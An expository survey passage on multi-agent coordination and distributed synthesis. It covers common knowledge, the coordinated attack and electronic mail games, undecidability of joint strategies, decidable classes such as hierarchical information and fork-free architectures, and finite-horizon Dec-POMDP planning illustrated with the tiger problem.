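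The number of deliveries plays the same role here as the history's number in the consensus games. General A cannot tell zero deliveries from one, B cannot tell one from two, and so on. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the two generals as a team with identical interests, playing against an environment that controls communication. Sending a message is therefore an ordinary move in a game against Nature, which decides whether the other general observes anything.

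Halpern and Moses turn the induction into two general results. First, whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, when messages can get lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would also have become common knowledge with every message lost. Together these imply that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks. The result covers deterministic protocols, in which each general's information fully determines their actions.

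### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but coordination can break down even without that requirement. Rubinstein (1989) found this in *The Electronic Mail Game*, where players maximize expected payoffs instead.

Two players each choose A or B. The right choice is A in state a and B in state b, but only player 1 learns the state. Each player gets 2 if both make the right choice, loses 4 if only that player chooses B, and gets 0 otherwise. In state b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

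The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof* gives state a probability 0.51 and state b probability 0.49. If each message gets lost with probability 0.1, the argument runs as follows:

1. In state a, B never pays more than A, so player 1 chooses A.
2. Suppose player 2's computer has sent nothing. Either the state is a, or it is b and the first message got lost, which has probability 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049. The chance of state a is therefore 0.51/0.559, or about 0.91, and player 2 does better with A.
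3. Suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Player 1 knows that the state is b. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.1, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The message is the likelier culprit, at about 0.53, and in that case player 2 chooses A. Choosing B would cost player 1 more than 1 on average, while choosing A costs nothing.
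4. The calculation in step 3 repeats for every later message. A player whose last message has gone unanswered always finds it likelier that the message got lost than that the reply did.

The players therefore choose A no matter how many messages they exchange, even after a hundred confirmations that the state is b. *Faulty Communication* reaches the same conclusion with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

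The failure depends on each player protecting their own payoff. A designer who can accept some risk does better by having player 1 choose B whenever the state is b and player 2 choose B after receiving at least one message. The players then make the right choices with probability 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.951, and on average both earn more than they would by always choosing A. But if player 1 were free to choose, they would abandon this plan when their message went unanswered, because A would then be better for their own payoff. The electronic mail game therefore shows why agents that choose for themselves may fail to coordinate. A centrally planned team can still have a high chance of success, though not a guarantee.

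### Common knowledge as the exact condition

In the examples, coordination fails where common knowledge is missing. Berwanger and Mathew also prove that, for any game and any history h ending in a state z, one can construct a consensus game that the players can win if and only if, at h, they have common knowledge that the state is z.

The construction is easiest to follow when Nature makes all the moves in the original game. At the start of the new game, Nature secretly picks one of two places to play:

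- In a copy of the original game, both players can always choose in and continue. Choosing out wins in state z and loses everywhere else.
- On a separate track, the players receive exactly the observations of h, one step at a time. They have to choose in until the end of the track, where they have to choose out.

As in every consensus game, the agents lose if they disagree. Without the separate track, they could avoid losing by always choosing "in". The track forces them to choose "out" after the observations of h.

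Suppose they have a winning joint strategy. They choose out at the end of the track, and h in the copy looks the same to both of them, so they choose out there too. Now consider all the histories in the copy where they choose out. If a history is in this collection, so is every history that looks like it to either player, because that player chooses out at both and the players never disagree. So no chain leads out of the collection. Every history in it ends in z, since choosing out anywhere else would lose. So at h it is common knowledge that the state is z.

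Conversely, suppose the players have this common knowledge at h. They can then choose out at exactly those histories of the same length as h where it is common knowledge that the state is z, and choose in at all other histories. Each player can follow this rule because a fact that is common knowledge at one history is also common knowledge at every history that a player cannot distinguish from it. The players never choose out in the wrong state, and they choose out at the end of the track.

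The equivalence applies to this family of consensus games. In other games, a team may not need to know the exact state, or may not fail when its members disagree. For example, the robots in the matching version of the lamp game did not need to know the colour.

### Checking for common knowledge

To test whether the state is common knowledge at a given history, a program can follow links to other histories until it finds one that ends in a different state. It needs little memory, because it can store one history at a time and all the histories in a chain have the same length. But it may take a long time, because a chain may pass through a large share of the possible histories. If a game can be in any of three states at each step, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories of 20 steps.

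Berwanger and Mathew prove that the test is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

The proof encodes a tiling puzzle as a game. The puzzle consists of a set of dominoes, rules for which ones may be neighbours, and a top row. A solution adds rows below the top one until a row is blank. In some histories of the game, both players see the same row, while in others player 1 sees one row and player 2 sees a neighbouring row. A chain of histories, linked by pairs that at least one player cannot tell apart, therefore represents a stack of rows in which each fits the next. The blank row appears in two histories that end in different states, so the players lack common knowledge of the state exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

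Finding out whether the players *ever* attain common knowledge of the state while the play stays within a given set of states is harder still. Berwanger and Mathew prove that no algorithm can do this for every game. A program can check any one history, but there are infinitely many, with no general limit on how long the first suitable one might be. Checking whether common knowledge keeps returning along every play is much easier, and this check helps identify games where synthesis is possible.

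Even when a winning strategy exists, following it can be difficult. Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Consensus Game Acceptors and Iterated Transductions*, study consensus games in which each player sees a sequence of symbols and then gives a single answer, yes or no. In one of their examples, a player who sees *aabb* has to answer yes because of this chain:

| Play | Player 1 sees | Player 2 sees |
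|---|---|---|
| 1 | a a b b | a ◁ ▷ b |
| 2 | a ◁ ▷ b | a ◁ ▷ b |
| 3 | a ◁ ▷ b | ◁ ▷ ◁ ▷ |
| 4 | ◁ ▷ ◁ ▷ | ◁ ▷ ◁ ▷ |
| 5 | ◁ ▷ ◁ ▷ | □ □ □ □ |
| 6 | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ |

Each play looks the same as the next to one of the players. The rules forbid the answer *no* only in play 6, where the observations have nothing in common with *aabb*, but this chain of plays extends the restriction back to play 1. The same holds for any number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s.

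Always answering yes would win this game, but Berwanger and van den Bogaard combine it with another game that forces the answer no for every other sequence of *a*'s and *b*'s. The players then have to compare two counts that can be arbitrarily large, so no finite-memory strategy wins, although a strategy with unlimited memory does. In other consensus games, every winning strategy is PSPACE-hard to carry out, so a team can have a guaranteed joint strategy and still be unable to compute its one yes-or-no answer in a reasonable time.

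### Acting by the clock

Halpern and Moses' result about lost messages still allows common knowledge that does not depend on messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The generals could have agreed in advance to attack at dawn on a certain day if the problem had allowed such plans. The timetable for lifting the cup works this way.

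Agents who follow a fixed timetable cannot respond to something that only one of them finds out. If only A's scouts can see whether the enemy has been reinforced, the agents need a message that is certain to arrive, but certain delivery alone does not give them common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues consider a message from Alice that always reaches Bob within a fixed time, say one second, but does not state when she sent it. After one second, Alice knows that Bob knows about it. Each further layer of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so they have 60 layers after a minute but never attain common knowledge.

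If Alice and Bob share a clock and Alice writes the sending time on her message, they can act together. A message marked 12:00:00 is certain to have arrived by 12:00:01, and both know when that time comes, so at 12:00:01 it becomes common knowledge that she sent it.

Real clocks never agree perfectly, and strictly speaking, even a tiny uncertainty about timing prevents new facts from becoming common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues suggest asking whether such small differences matter for the task. If two robots have clocks that differ by at most 10 milliseconds, and the cup stays level as long as they lift within 50 milliseconds of each other, the designer can safely treat the lifts as simultaneous. For a task that tolerates only one millisecond, this assumption would give a false guarantee.

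### Allowing a delay

Some goals do not require the agents to act at the same moment. If the generals only have to attack within an hour of each other, and the messenger always arrives within an hour, A can send the order and attack immediately, and B can attack when the order arrives. If B only has to attack eventually, the messenger can take any amount of time, as long as he arrives.

Both plans depend on reliable delivery. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, the generals cannot guarantee even that when one attacks, the other eventually will, unless they use a protocol in which neither ever attacks. Relaxing the deadline therefore helps when messages are slow, but not when they can get lost.

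### Accepting a small risk

A team that doesn't need a guarantee can use a plan that is very likely to succeed. Suppose each messenger gets lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers with the same order and then attacks at the agreed time, whether or not any of them got through. B attacks if at least one arrives. The plan fails only if all three get lost, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A fourth messenger would reduce this to 0.0001, but no number of messengers would reduce it to zero.

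The calculation also assumes that the messengers fail independently. If all three take the same road, one enemy patrol can stop them all, and the chance of failure may be close to 0.1. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the probability of failure is often hard to establish in the situations that the generals' problem represents.

A designer who cannot estimate message losses can assume that an opponent chooses them. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyse a protocol by Varghese and Lynch for this case. The opponent decides in advance which messages will be lost, but cannot see the generals' random choices. The generals exchange messages for R rounds. They must not attack if either is against it, and must attack if both are in favour and every message arrives.

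One general secretly draws a random number, the *key*, from 1 to R and includes it in the messages. Each general also keeps track of a *level*. Level 1 means knowing that both are in favour, level 2 means also knowing that the other knows this, and so on. A general attacks if they have learned the key and their level is at least equal to it. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the generals can disagree only if the key equals the higher level. Because the opponent does not know the key, it can cause a disagreement with probability at most 1/R.

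Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol does better, using another chain of look-alike histories. The chain runs from a history where no messages arrive and the generals attack with probability 0 to one where every message arrives and they attack with probability 1. Any two neighbouring histories look the same to one of the generals, who therefore attacks with the same probability in both. In each history, the other general's probability can differ from this by at most the permitted risk of disagreement. The probability of attacking therefore rises along the chain in steps limited by that risk, and the chain is short enough that the risk must be at least 1/R. To keep the risk at 0.001 against such an opponent, the generals need 1,000 rounds of messages, whereas three messengers were enough when the losses were independent and their probability was known.

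## Whether the existence of a joint strategy can be decided

Repeated subset constructions may miss a winning joint strategy, and the epistemic unfolding may grow forever. No program can avoid such problems in every game, because the existence of a guaranteed joint strategy for a team is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm halts with the correct answer for every game. Peterson and Reif (1979) proved this in *Multiple-person alternation* for two agents that only have to reach a goal state. Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved it for two programs that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate, with goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

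With a single agent, the subset construction can always decide whether a strategy exists. With two agents, the difficulty arises because each must take into account what might be true of the other.

### How a game can contain a computation

The standard proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given Turing machine ever halts. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer with a finite program, an endless tape of cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every machine. The proof turns any machine into a game that the team can win only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every game, whether the team can win would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

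A *configuration* describes the machine at one moment: what is on the tape, where the head is and which line of its program it has reached. Call the starting configuration C₀, the next one C₁, and so on. Once the machine halts, its configuration stays the same. The following simplified game shows how Nature can force two robots to reproduce these configurations:

1. At each step, each robot's lamp either flashes or stays dark, and a robot sees only its own lamp. The two lamps always do the same thing, except that Nature may once flash robot 2's lamp alone.
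2. The robots end this phase by pressing "stop" at the same step.
3. Each robot spells out a configuration, one cell per step, without seeing what the other spells. They finish by pressing "end" at the same step. The last cell must be blank and without the head, so that neither robot can cut off the part that matters.

The team wins if its answers satisfy every rule that applies:

| What the robots saw | What they have to spell |
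|---|---|
| robot 1 saw no flashes | robot 1 spells C₀ |
| both saw the same flashes | both spell the same configuration |
| robot 2 saw one extra flash | robot 2 spells the configuration that comes one step after robot 1's |
| robot 1's lamp flashed at every step | robot 1 spells a configuration in which the machine has halted |

This game has finitely many states. Each state records which rows of the table apply and the last few cells the robots spelled. This information is enough to compare two configurations, because each cell depends only on three neighbouring cells one step earlier.

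A robot that has seen k flashes must spell Cₖ. If robot 2 has seen one flash, robot 1 may have seen none and be spelling C₀, so robot 2 must spell C₁. If robot 1 has seen one flash, robot 2 may have seen the same one, so robot 1 must also spell C₁. If robot 2 has seen two flashes, robot 1 may have seen only one and be spelling C₁, so robot 2 must spell C₂. The claim follows for every k by induction.

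Suppose the plan is to press "stop" after T steps. Nature can flash both lamps at every step, so robot 1 has to spell C_T, and the last rule requires the machine to have halted by step T. If the machine never halts, no choice of T works. If it halts after 1,000 steps, the designer can tell both robots to stop then and each spell the configuration that matches its number of flashes. The team therefore has a guaranteed joint strategy exactly when the machine halts.

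According to *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014), each program in Pnueli and Rosner's version has to output the machine's whole run, with blanks between configurations. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) describes how the environment can catch mistakes by shifting the two runs against each other and comparing what the programs output at the same time. Neither program has access to the size of the shift, so the only safe output is the true run.

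A small change to the game turns its goal into a safety goal. Nature now decides when the flashing stops, the robots spell out configurations forever, and they lose if a halted configuration ever appears. The team then has a guaranteed joint strategy if and only if the machine never halts.

*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that the problem can stay undecidable even when all agents must run the same program. Undecidability means that no program can answer the question for every game, but each game has a definite answer, which a program may find quickly. Berwanger and Mathew cite a survey by Muscholl and Walukiewicz, who knew of no evidence that real systems contain such constructions and no systematic reason to rule them out.

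### Answers that a program can still confirm

If a guaranteed joint strategy exists for a reachability goal, a program can always confirm that it exists. Such a strategy is a strong plan, so the team always succeeds within some fixed number N of steps.

The program can therefore try every joint strategy for one step, then every one for two steps, and so on, until it finds one that works. In the game where two robots have to grab and lift a cup, it finds none with one or two steps, then finds "grab, squeeze, lift" with three. As in the lamp game with several presses, there are soon too many joint strategies to try them all in practice.

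If no guaranteed joint strategy exists, this search never ends. For any formula that computes a step limit from the size of the game, some winnable game needs more steps than the limit allows. Otherwise, a program could search up to the limit and answer "no" if it had found no strategy, and this would decide every reachability game, which no program can do.

If the goal is a safety goal and no guaranteed joint strategy exists, the program can always confirm this. The joint strategies that keep the team safe for the first h steps, for all values of h, form a tree, because each one extends a safe joint strategy for h − 1 steps. Each has only finitely many extensions to the next step. If there were a safe joint strategy for every h, the tree would be infinite. By König's lemma, an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an infinite branch, which here is a joint strategy that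 keeps the team safe forever. So if no such strategy exists, the program eventually reaches a horizon at which every joint strategy fails.

The program can search for a joint strategy at the same time. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* describes *bounded synthesis*, which fixes the size of the controllers, writes the requirements as a system of constraints and searches for a solution. If the program raises the size step by step, it eventually finds a finite-memory solution if there is one. Together, the two searches settle every safety game except those that the team can win only with unlimited memory.

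Some games must be of that kind, since otherwise the combined search would decide every game. For many machines that run forever, the safety version of the lamp game is an example, because the robots have to reproduce longer and longer tapes. Reachability goals never require unlimited memory, since a plan that always succeeds within N steps is finite.

| Goal | "A guaranteed joint strategy exists" | "None exists" |
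|---|---|---|
| reachability | a program can always confirm it | no program can confirm it in every case |
| safety | a program can confirm it if finite memory is enough | a program can always confirm it |

Goals that concern the whole infinite play, such as returning to a charging station again and again, can lead to higher degrees of undecidability, a result Berwanger and Mathew credit to Janin.

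### Agents ordered from best to worst informed

A designer can often avoid an endless search by checking whether the game belongs to a class for which an algorithm can decide if a joint strategy exists. The oldest such class is games with *hierarchical information*, in which the agents can be ordered so that each one knows everything the later ones observe.

In the lamp game, for example, the team could win without simulating the machine if robot 2 could also see robot 1's lamp. When robot 1's lamp flashed at every step, robot 1 could spell any halted configuration the designer had picked in advance, and robot 2 would know to match it. The chain that forced the robots to spell the true run depends on robot 2 not knowing what robot 1 saw.

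*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) distinguishes two versions of the condition. One is *hierarchical observation*, which both cup games have. A designer can test for it by checking that each block of the better-informed agent's partition lies inside one block of the next agent's partition.

The more general version lets agents use their memory. Suppose robot 1 sees a lamp's current colour, while robot 2 sees the colour from one step earlier. Robot 1's current observation doesn't include robot 2's reading, but robot 1 can remember it from the previous step. Berwanger and colleagues reduce this case to hierarchical observation by adding a small machine that computes the less-informed agent's observations from the better-informed agent's. They report that checking the general version also has relatively low complexity.

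To find a joint strategy, the method first solves the game as if the best-informed agent made every decision. It then considers the other agents in order, from most to least informed, and discards solutions that each agent could not carry out. If the team has a guaranteed joint strategy, the method finds one with finite memory.

The drawback is that the running time for n agents can be a tower of exponentials n levels high, and Berwanger and colleagues note that Peterson and Reif proved this unavoidable. According to *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, the running time depends on the number of different levels of information, and each additional group of agents with the same information adds one exponential. Merging agents that see the same things can therefore save far more time than using faster hardware.

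Berwanger and colleagues prove that the problem remains decidable even if the agents swap places in the order during play, for example because two robots take turns as the scout. It also remains decidable if the order temporarily breaks down but keeps returning throughout every play, provided that every agent can observe whatever the goal depends on.

Hierarchical information does not always make the problem decidable when the goal mentions what an agent knows, as in "robot 2 never learns the password". *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) explains that the problem is then decidable if each agent knows only its own strategy, but undecidable if the agents know each other's strategies and use this knowledge to rule out histories.

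Another restriction is to make every action public, so that agents may start with different information but see everything that happens afterwards. In the model of *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019), a program can then decide whether a joint strategy exists using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

### Wiring without an information fork

Engineers often know how a system's programs connect before they have settled on a goal. *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) gives a test for decidability that needs only the system's *architecture*, which lists the programs, the environment and the variables that each sends to the others.

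An *information fork* is a pair of programs, both still to be designed, that each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully work out. The information may arrive directly or through other programs. Finkbeiner and Schewe prove that the architectures without a fork are exactly those for which an algorithm can decide, for any goal, whether a joint strategy exists.

| Architecture | Information fork? | Decidable for every goal? |
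|---|---|---|
| two programs, each with its own private input | yes | no |
| the same two programs, but one of the inputs goes to both | no | yes |
| a pipeline: only the first program has outside input, and each sends messages to the next | no | yes |
| a two-way ring of five programs | yes | no |
| the same ring, with one program of the forked pair already written | no | yes |

In a pipeline, each program can predict what the later ones receive, because all of it has passed through that program. In the ring, the environment can send information round one side to one program and different information round the other side to its neighbour. Fixing the code for one of these two programs removes the fork, because the algorithm no longer has to choose strategies for both. Removing one of the two programs also removes the fork, so a two-way ring of four programs is decidable.

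With n programs and v variables, the test takes time of order n² · v. For ten programs and 50 variables, that is 5,000 basic operations, up to a constant factor. If there is no fork, Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm orders the programs by how well informed they are and merges those that are equally informed. It also drops messages from less-informed programs to better-informed ones, because the better-informed programs can already predict them. The algorithm then eliminates the programs in the resulting hierarchy one at a time, starting with the best informed.

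Berwanger and Mathew point out that a particular game on an architecture with a fork may still be solvable if the forked information does not matter for the goal, or if the difference in knowledge disappears after a few steps. However, the test assumes that all programs share a clock. Without a shared clock, the problem is undecidable for any system with two or more programs to design.

### Common knowledge that keeps returning

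Berwanger and Mathew found a class of games in which the state becomes common knowledge again and again along every play. The class does not require any order among the agents, and their information may differ in any way between these moments. For example, several robots could work with private sensors and all read a shared display of the current state every ten steps.

Berwanger and Mathew prove that common knowledge of the state returns on every play exactly when mutual knowledge does. A program can therefore check whether common knowledge returns by following only two histories at once, the actual one and one that some agent cannot distinguish from it. The test is in NLogSpace, so it needs very little memory and runs in polynomial time.

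They also bound the length of the gaps. In a game with m states that passes the test, the agents never go more than m² steps (400 for a game with 20 states) without common knowledge of the state. If they did, there would be a play in which, at every step of the gap, some agent confused the actual state with a different one. There are at most m² pairs of states, so some pair would occur twice. Nature could then repeat the steps in between forever, and common knowledge would never return.

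The moments of common knowledge divide the game into pieces that a program can handle separately. For each state, the program works out which outcomes the team can force by the next such moment. Everyone knows the state at these moments, so the program can then join the pieces into a game with perfect information.

Deciding whether a guaranteed joint strategy exists is NEXPTIME-complete for these games, as it is when the number of steps is fixed. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of these. Constructing the strategies takes at most doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME), and each agent needs a controller of at most exponential size. This is a lot of computation, but it doesn't grow by another exponential with each new level of information, as it does for a hierarchy.

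The condition applies to every play, including those in which the agents act foolishly, so some easy games fail it. In the game where robot 0 has to turn a cup before both robots lift it, both can wait forever, and robot 1 then never learns which way the cup faces. That game is still decidable because robot 0 sees everything robot 1 does. The robots with private sensors and a shared display pass the test for common knowledge, though they may have no order. A designer should therefore try both tests.

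### Two programs with unreliable links

When messages are unreliable, there may be no fixed order of agents by how much they know, because the better-informed agent can change with every delivery. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) determines when synthesis is decidable for two programs that exchange such messages. In each round, both programs send everything they have seen, and at least one of the messages arrives. Neither program learns whether its own message arrived.

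If any such pattern of deliveries is possible, the problem is undecidable. This may be surprising, since the programs share so much. But one round already produces a chain of three histories that look alike:

| History | What arrives | Which program confuses it with the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only program 1's message | program 2, which receives a message in both |
| 2 | both messages | program 1, which receives a message in both |
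| 3 | only program 2's message | – |

Each further round replaces every history in the chain with three, so after ten rounds there is a single chain of 59,049 histories. This much uncertainty between the programs can arise even without private inputs.

The undecidability proof uses the chain as memory for a *counter machine*, a computer whose only storage is two counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Halting is undecidable for these machines too. The proof represents a counter with value c by marking a fraction 1/3ᶜ of the histories. Suppose there are 81 histories and the counter is 2, so 9 are marked. The next round has 243 histories, and the programs must mark 9 of them to raise the counter to 3, 27 to leave it at 2, or 81 to lower it to 1.

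An LTL goal can only compare the two outputs within one history. But a program must give the same output in any two histories it cannot distinguish, so a requirement on each history links that history to its neighbours in the chain. Together, these requirements force the correct number of marks along the whole chain, even though no program observes all of it. The programs can then satisfy the goal forever exactly when the counter machine never halts.

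Restricting which deliveries can occur may break the chain into pieces. Bollig and colleagues prove that, for every restriction a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable if and only if the programs can repeatedly solve *consensus*, in which each program proposes a value and both then settle on one of the two proposals. Starting from any point in a play, the programs must be able to reach consensus on new proposals within some fixed number of rounds.

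Synthesis is decidable if both messages are certain to arrive in every tenth round, even if the other rounds are unreliable, because the programs can exchange proposals in the next reliable round and both choose the smaller one. It is also decidable if the link always delivers program 1's messages, because both programs can adopt program 1's proposal.

The undecidability proof still works if the network is guaranteed to become reliable eventually, but with no limit on when. Any finite sequence of deliveries is then still possible, and because the counter-machine goal is a safety goal, any violation of it shows up after finitely many rounds.

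*Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) studies two programs that get immediate acknowledgements, so both know which messages arrived. According to Bollig and colleagues' summary of its main theorem, synthesis is then decidable exactly when there is a limit on how many rounds in a row can pass without a delivery. Bollig and colleagues assume at least one delivery per round, so adding such acknowledgements to their setting would always make synthesis decidable.

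The proofs of the undecidability result and the full characterisation are computer-checked in Lean. Bollig and colleagues had expected the unrestricted problem to be decidable and spent years proving special cases. They then changed direction, and after weeks of prompting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the undecidability proof, which uses counter machines. The researchers found the connection to consensus without AI.

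For a fixed restriction in the decidable class, Bollig and colleagues' algorithm takes at most quadruply exponential time, and any algorithm needs at least doubly exponential time on some inputs. Their algorithm outputs rules that the programs can compute, but Bollig and colleagues do not claim that the programs can follow these rules with finite memory.

The characterisation does not cover rounds in which both messages are lost, and Bollig and colleagues leave open which restrictions make synthesis decidable when such rounds can occur. They observe that their technique also proves undecidability for two programs with independent inputs and no communication, the case Pnueli and Rosner studied. If agents can never exchange messages, a designer can therefore count on an answer only when one of the other conditions holds, such as an order of information.

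### Placing a problem

A problem may fit several rows of this table, and the designer can then use the method that needs the least computation. Failing a test rules out only that method, since a program may still find an answer for a game outside every class.

| Problem | How to check | Can a program decide whether a joint strategy exists? |
|---|---|---|
| the number of steps is fixed | read it off the model | yes; NEXPTIME-complete |
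| the state keeps becoming common knowledge | follow pairs of histories; NLogSpace | yes; NEXPTIME-complete, with strategies in 2EXPTIME |
| the agents form an order from best to worst informed | compare what each pair of agents can tell apart | yes; one more exponential for each level of information |
| the wiring is fixed, but the goal is not | look for an information fork; time of order n² · v | for every goal if there is no fork; otherwise only for some goals |
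| two programs exchange messages, and at least one arrives per round | ask whether they can repeatedly reach consensus in bounded time | yes if they can, in at most quadruply exponential time; otherwise not for every goal |
| none of these, with a reachability goal | – | not in general; trying longer and longer horizons finds a joint strategy if one exists |
| none of these, with a safety goal | – | not in general; longer horizons reveal when none exists, and larger controllers reveal any finite-memory solution |

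## Planning with a limited horizon or limited memory

A team that must finish within a fixed number of steps has only finitely many deterministic joint strategies, so a program can in principle find the best one by trying them all. The same is true if each agent can use only a fixed number of memory states, however long the team acts. Either limit avoids the undecidability of the general problem, but the search can still be enormous. If the search fails, a longer plan or more memory might still succeed.

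### The tiger problem

Researchers have tested planners on the decentralised tiger problem since 2003. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent either listens or opens one of the doors. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Neither observes what the other does or hears. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door again and play continues.

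| What the agents do | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| one opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| both listen | −2 |
| both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| they open different doors | −100 |
| one opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

As in Brafman and colleagues' work, an agent's strategy is a tree, here called a *policy tree*. A tree for T steps has 1 + |O| + … + |O|ᵀ⁻¹ nodes, where |O| is the number of observations. With |A| actions to choose from at each node, the number of trees per agent is

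|A|^((|O|ᵀ − 1)/(|O| − 1)).

The tiger problem has 3 actions and 2 observations:

| Horizon | Nodes per tree | Strategies per agent | Joint strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 206 trillion |

At horizon 3, the best joint strategy has both agents listen twice. An agent that heard the tiger on the same side both times then opens the other door, and an agent that heard it once on each side listens again. Each agent hears correctly twice with probability 0.7225, wrongly twice with probability 0.0225, and once each way with probability 0.255. Weighting the rewards by these probabilities gives an expected reward of 9.19 for the last step. Subtracting 4 for the first two steps leaves 5.19, the optimum that *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* reports.

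That paper works with *sequences* of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left, open right", instead of listing whole trees. An agent has only 129 sequences at horizon 3 and 777 at horizon 4. The program marks each sequence as used or unused, under two rules: an agent has exactly one first action, and after every sequence it uses, it has exactly one next action for each observation. A standard optimiser finds the best marks. In 2007 this method solved horizon 4 in 72 seconds, while the only earlier exact method that could solve it took hours. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon.

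The program can ignore strategies that use coins, because a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint strategy that is deterministic. If an agent flips a coin to choose between two strategies, the expected reward is an average of the two strategies' expected rewards, so always using the better one is at least as good. This argument applies only when the probabilities are known. In the lamp game, a coin helped because the designer was guarding against the worst colour.

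### What a fixed horizon costs in general

Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXPTIME-complete to decide whether some joint strategy earns at least K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of states. This holds with only two agents, even if their observations together always identify the state. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every instance of this problem.

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) note in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** that finding a joint strategy within a given distance of the optimum is also NEXP-hard, so accepting a near-optimal strategy doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

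*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) studies teams with many interchangeable agents, where swapping the actions or observations of two agents makes no relevant difference. A program can exploit this by tracking only how many agents follow each strategy. In the paper's example, 12 agents each have two actions, two observations and two steps, which gives each agent 8 strategies. There are 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint strategies, but only 50,388 ways to divide 12 agents among 8 strategies.

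Karabulut and Braun prove that their method finds an exact optimum in time polynomial in the number of agents when the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and groups of interchangeable agents are fixed. With only a few agents, the counting takes more computation than it saves. The method also does not slow the growth in running time as the horizon lengthens.

### Why a distribution over states is not enough

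A single agent that can't see the state can plan with a *belief*, a probability for each state. The belief summarises everything the agent has seen that matters for its future rewards. In a team, a belief about the state isn't enough, because the rewards also depend on what the other agents do, and their actions depend on what they have seen.

An agent with the same belief about the state may need to take opposite actions, depending on what the other agent will do. Suppose agent 1 in the tiger problem has heard the tiger on the left twice, and one step remains. It believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If agent 2 is going to listen, agent 1 should open the right door, for an expected reward of 5.7. But if agent 2 is going to open the left door whatever it has heard, agent 1 should open the left door too. The expected reward is then −47.9, compared with −97.7 for listening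 and −100 for opening the right door.

The planner can't rely on a distribution over states either. Before anyone has listened, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The planner still assigns these probabilities after both agents have listened twice, because it doesn't know what they heard. Yet with one step left, the team can expect at best −2 if no one has listened and 9.19 if both agents have listened twice. The values differ because listening gives each agent private information that is correlated with the tiger's location and with the other agent's information.

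The planner therefore needs a joint distribution over states and histories, called the *occupancy state*. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) defines it for games between opponents. For a team with no public information, the same idea gives

oₜ(s, h¹, …, hⁿ) = the probability that the state is s and each agent i has history hⁱ, given the rules chosen so far.

At each step, the planner chooses a *decision rule* for every agent, which assigns an action to each history the agent may have. The planner can compute the next occupancy state exactly from the current one and these rules. It can therefore use the occupancy state as a single agent uses a belief, and work backwards from the last step. The agents never learn the occupancy state during play and only follow the rules they received.

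The drawback of the occupancy state is its size. In the tiger problem, it has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 entries after two listens, and the planner has 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairs of rules to choose from. After ten listens, the occupancy state has over two million entries. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* notes that the space of occupancy states grows exponentially with time and with the number of agents.

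### Using what all the agents can see

The planner's task becomes easier if the agents share some information. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024), the planner receives public observations but sees neither the state nor the agents' joint history. It can plan separately for each public observation because every agent will know which one occurred. With this *common-information approach*, each rule only has to specify how an agent uses its private information.

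Suppose that in the tiger problem both agents hear the first sound through a shared microphone, and only the second sound is private. For each shared sound, an agent needs an action for each of the two possible private sounds, which gives 9 rules per agent and 81 pairs of rules. The planner solves this smaller problem once for each of the two shared sounds, so it compares 162 pairs instead of 6,561. According to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, this approach still takes exponential time in general, and many teams have no common information.

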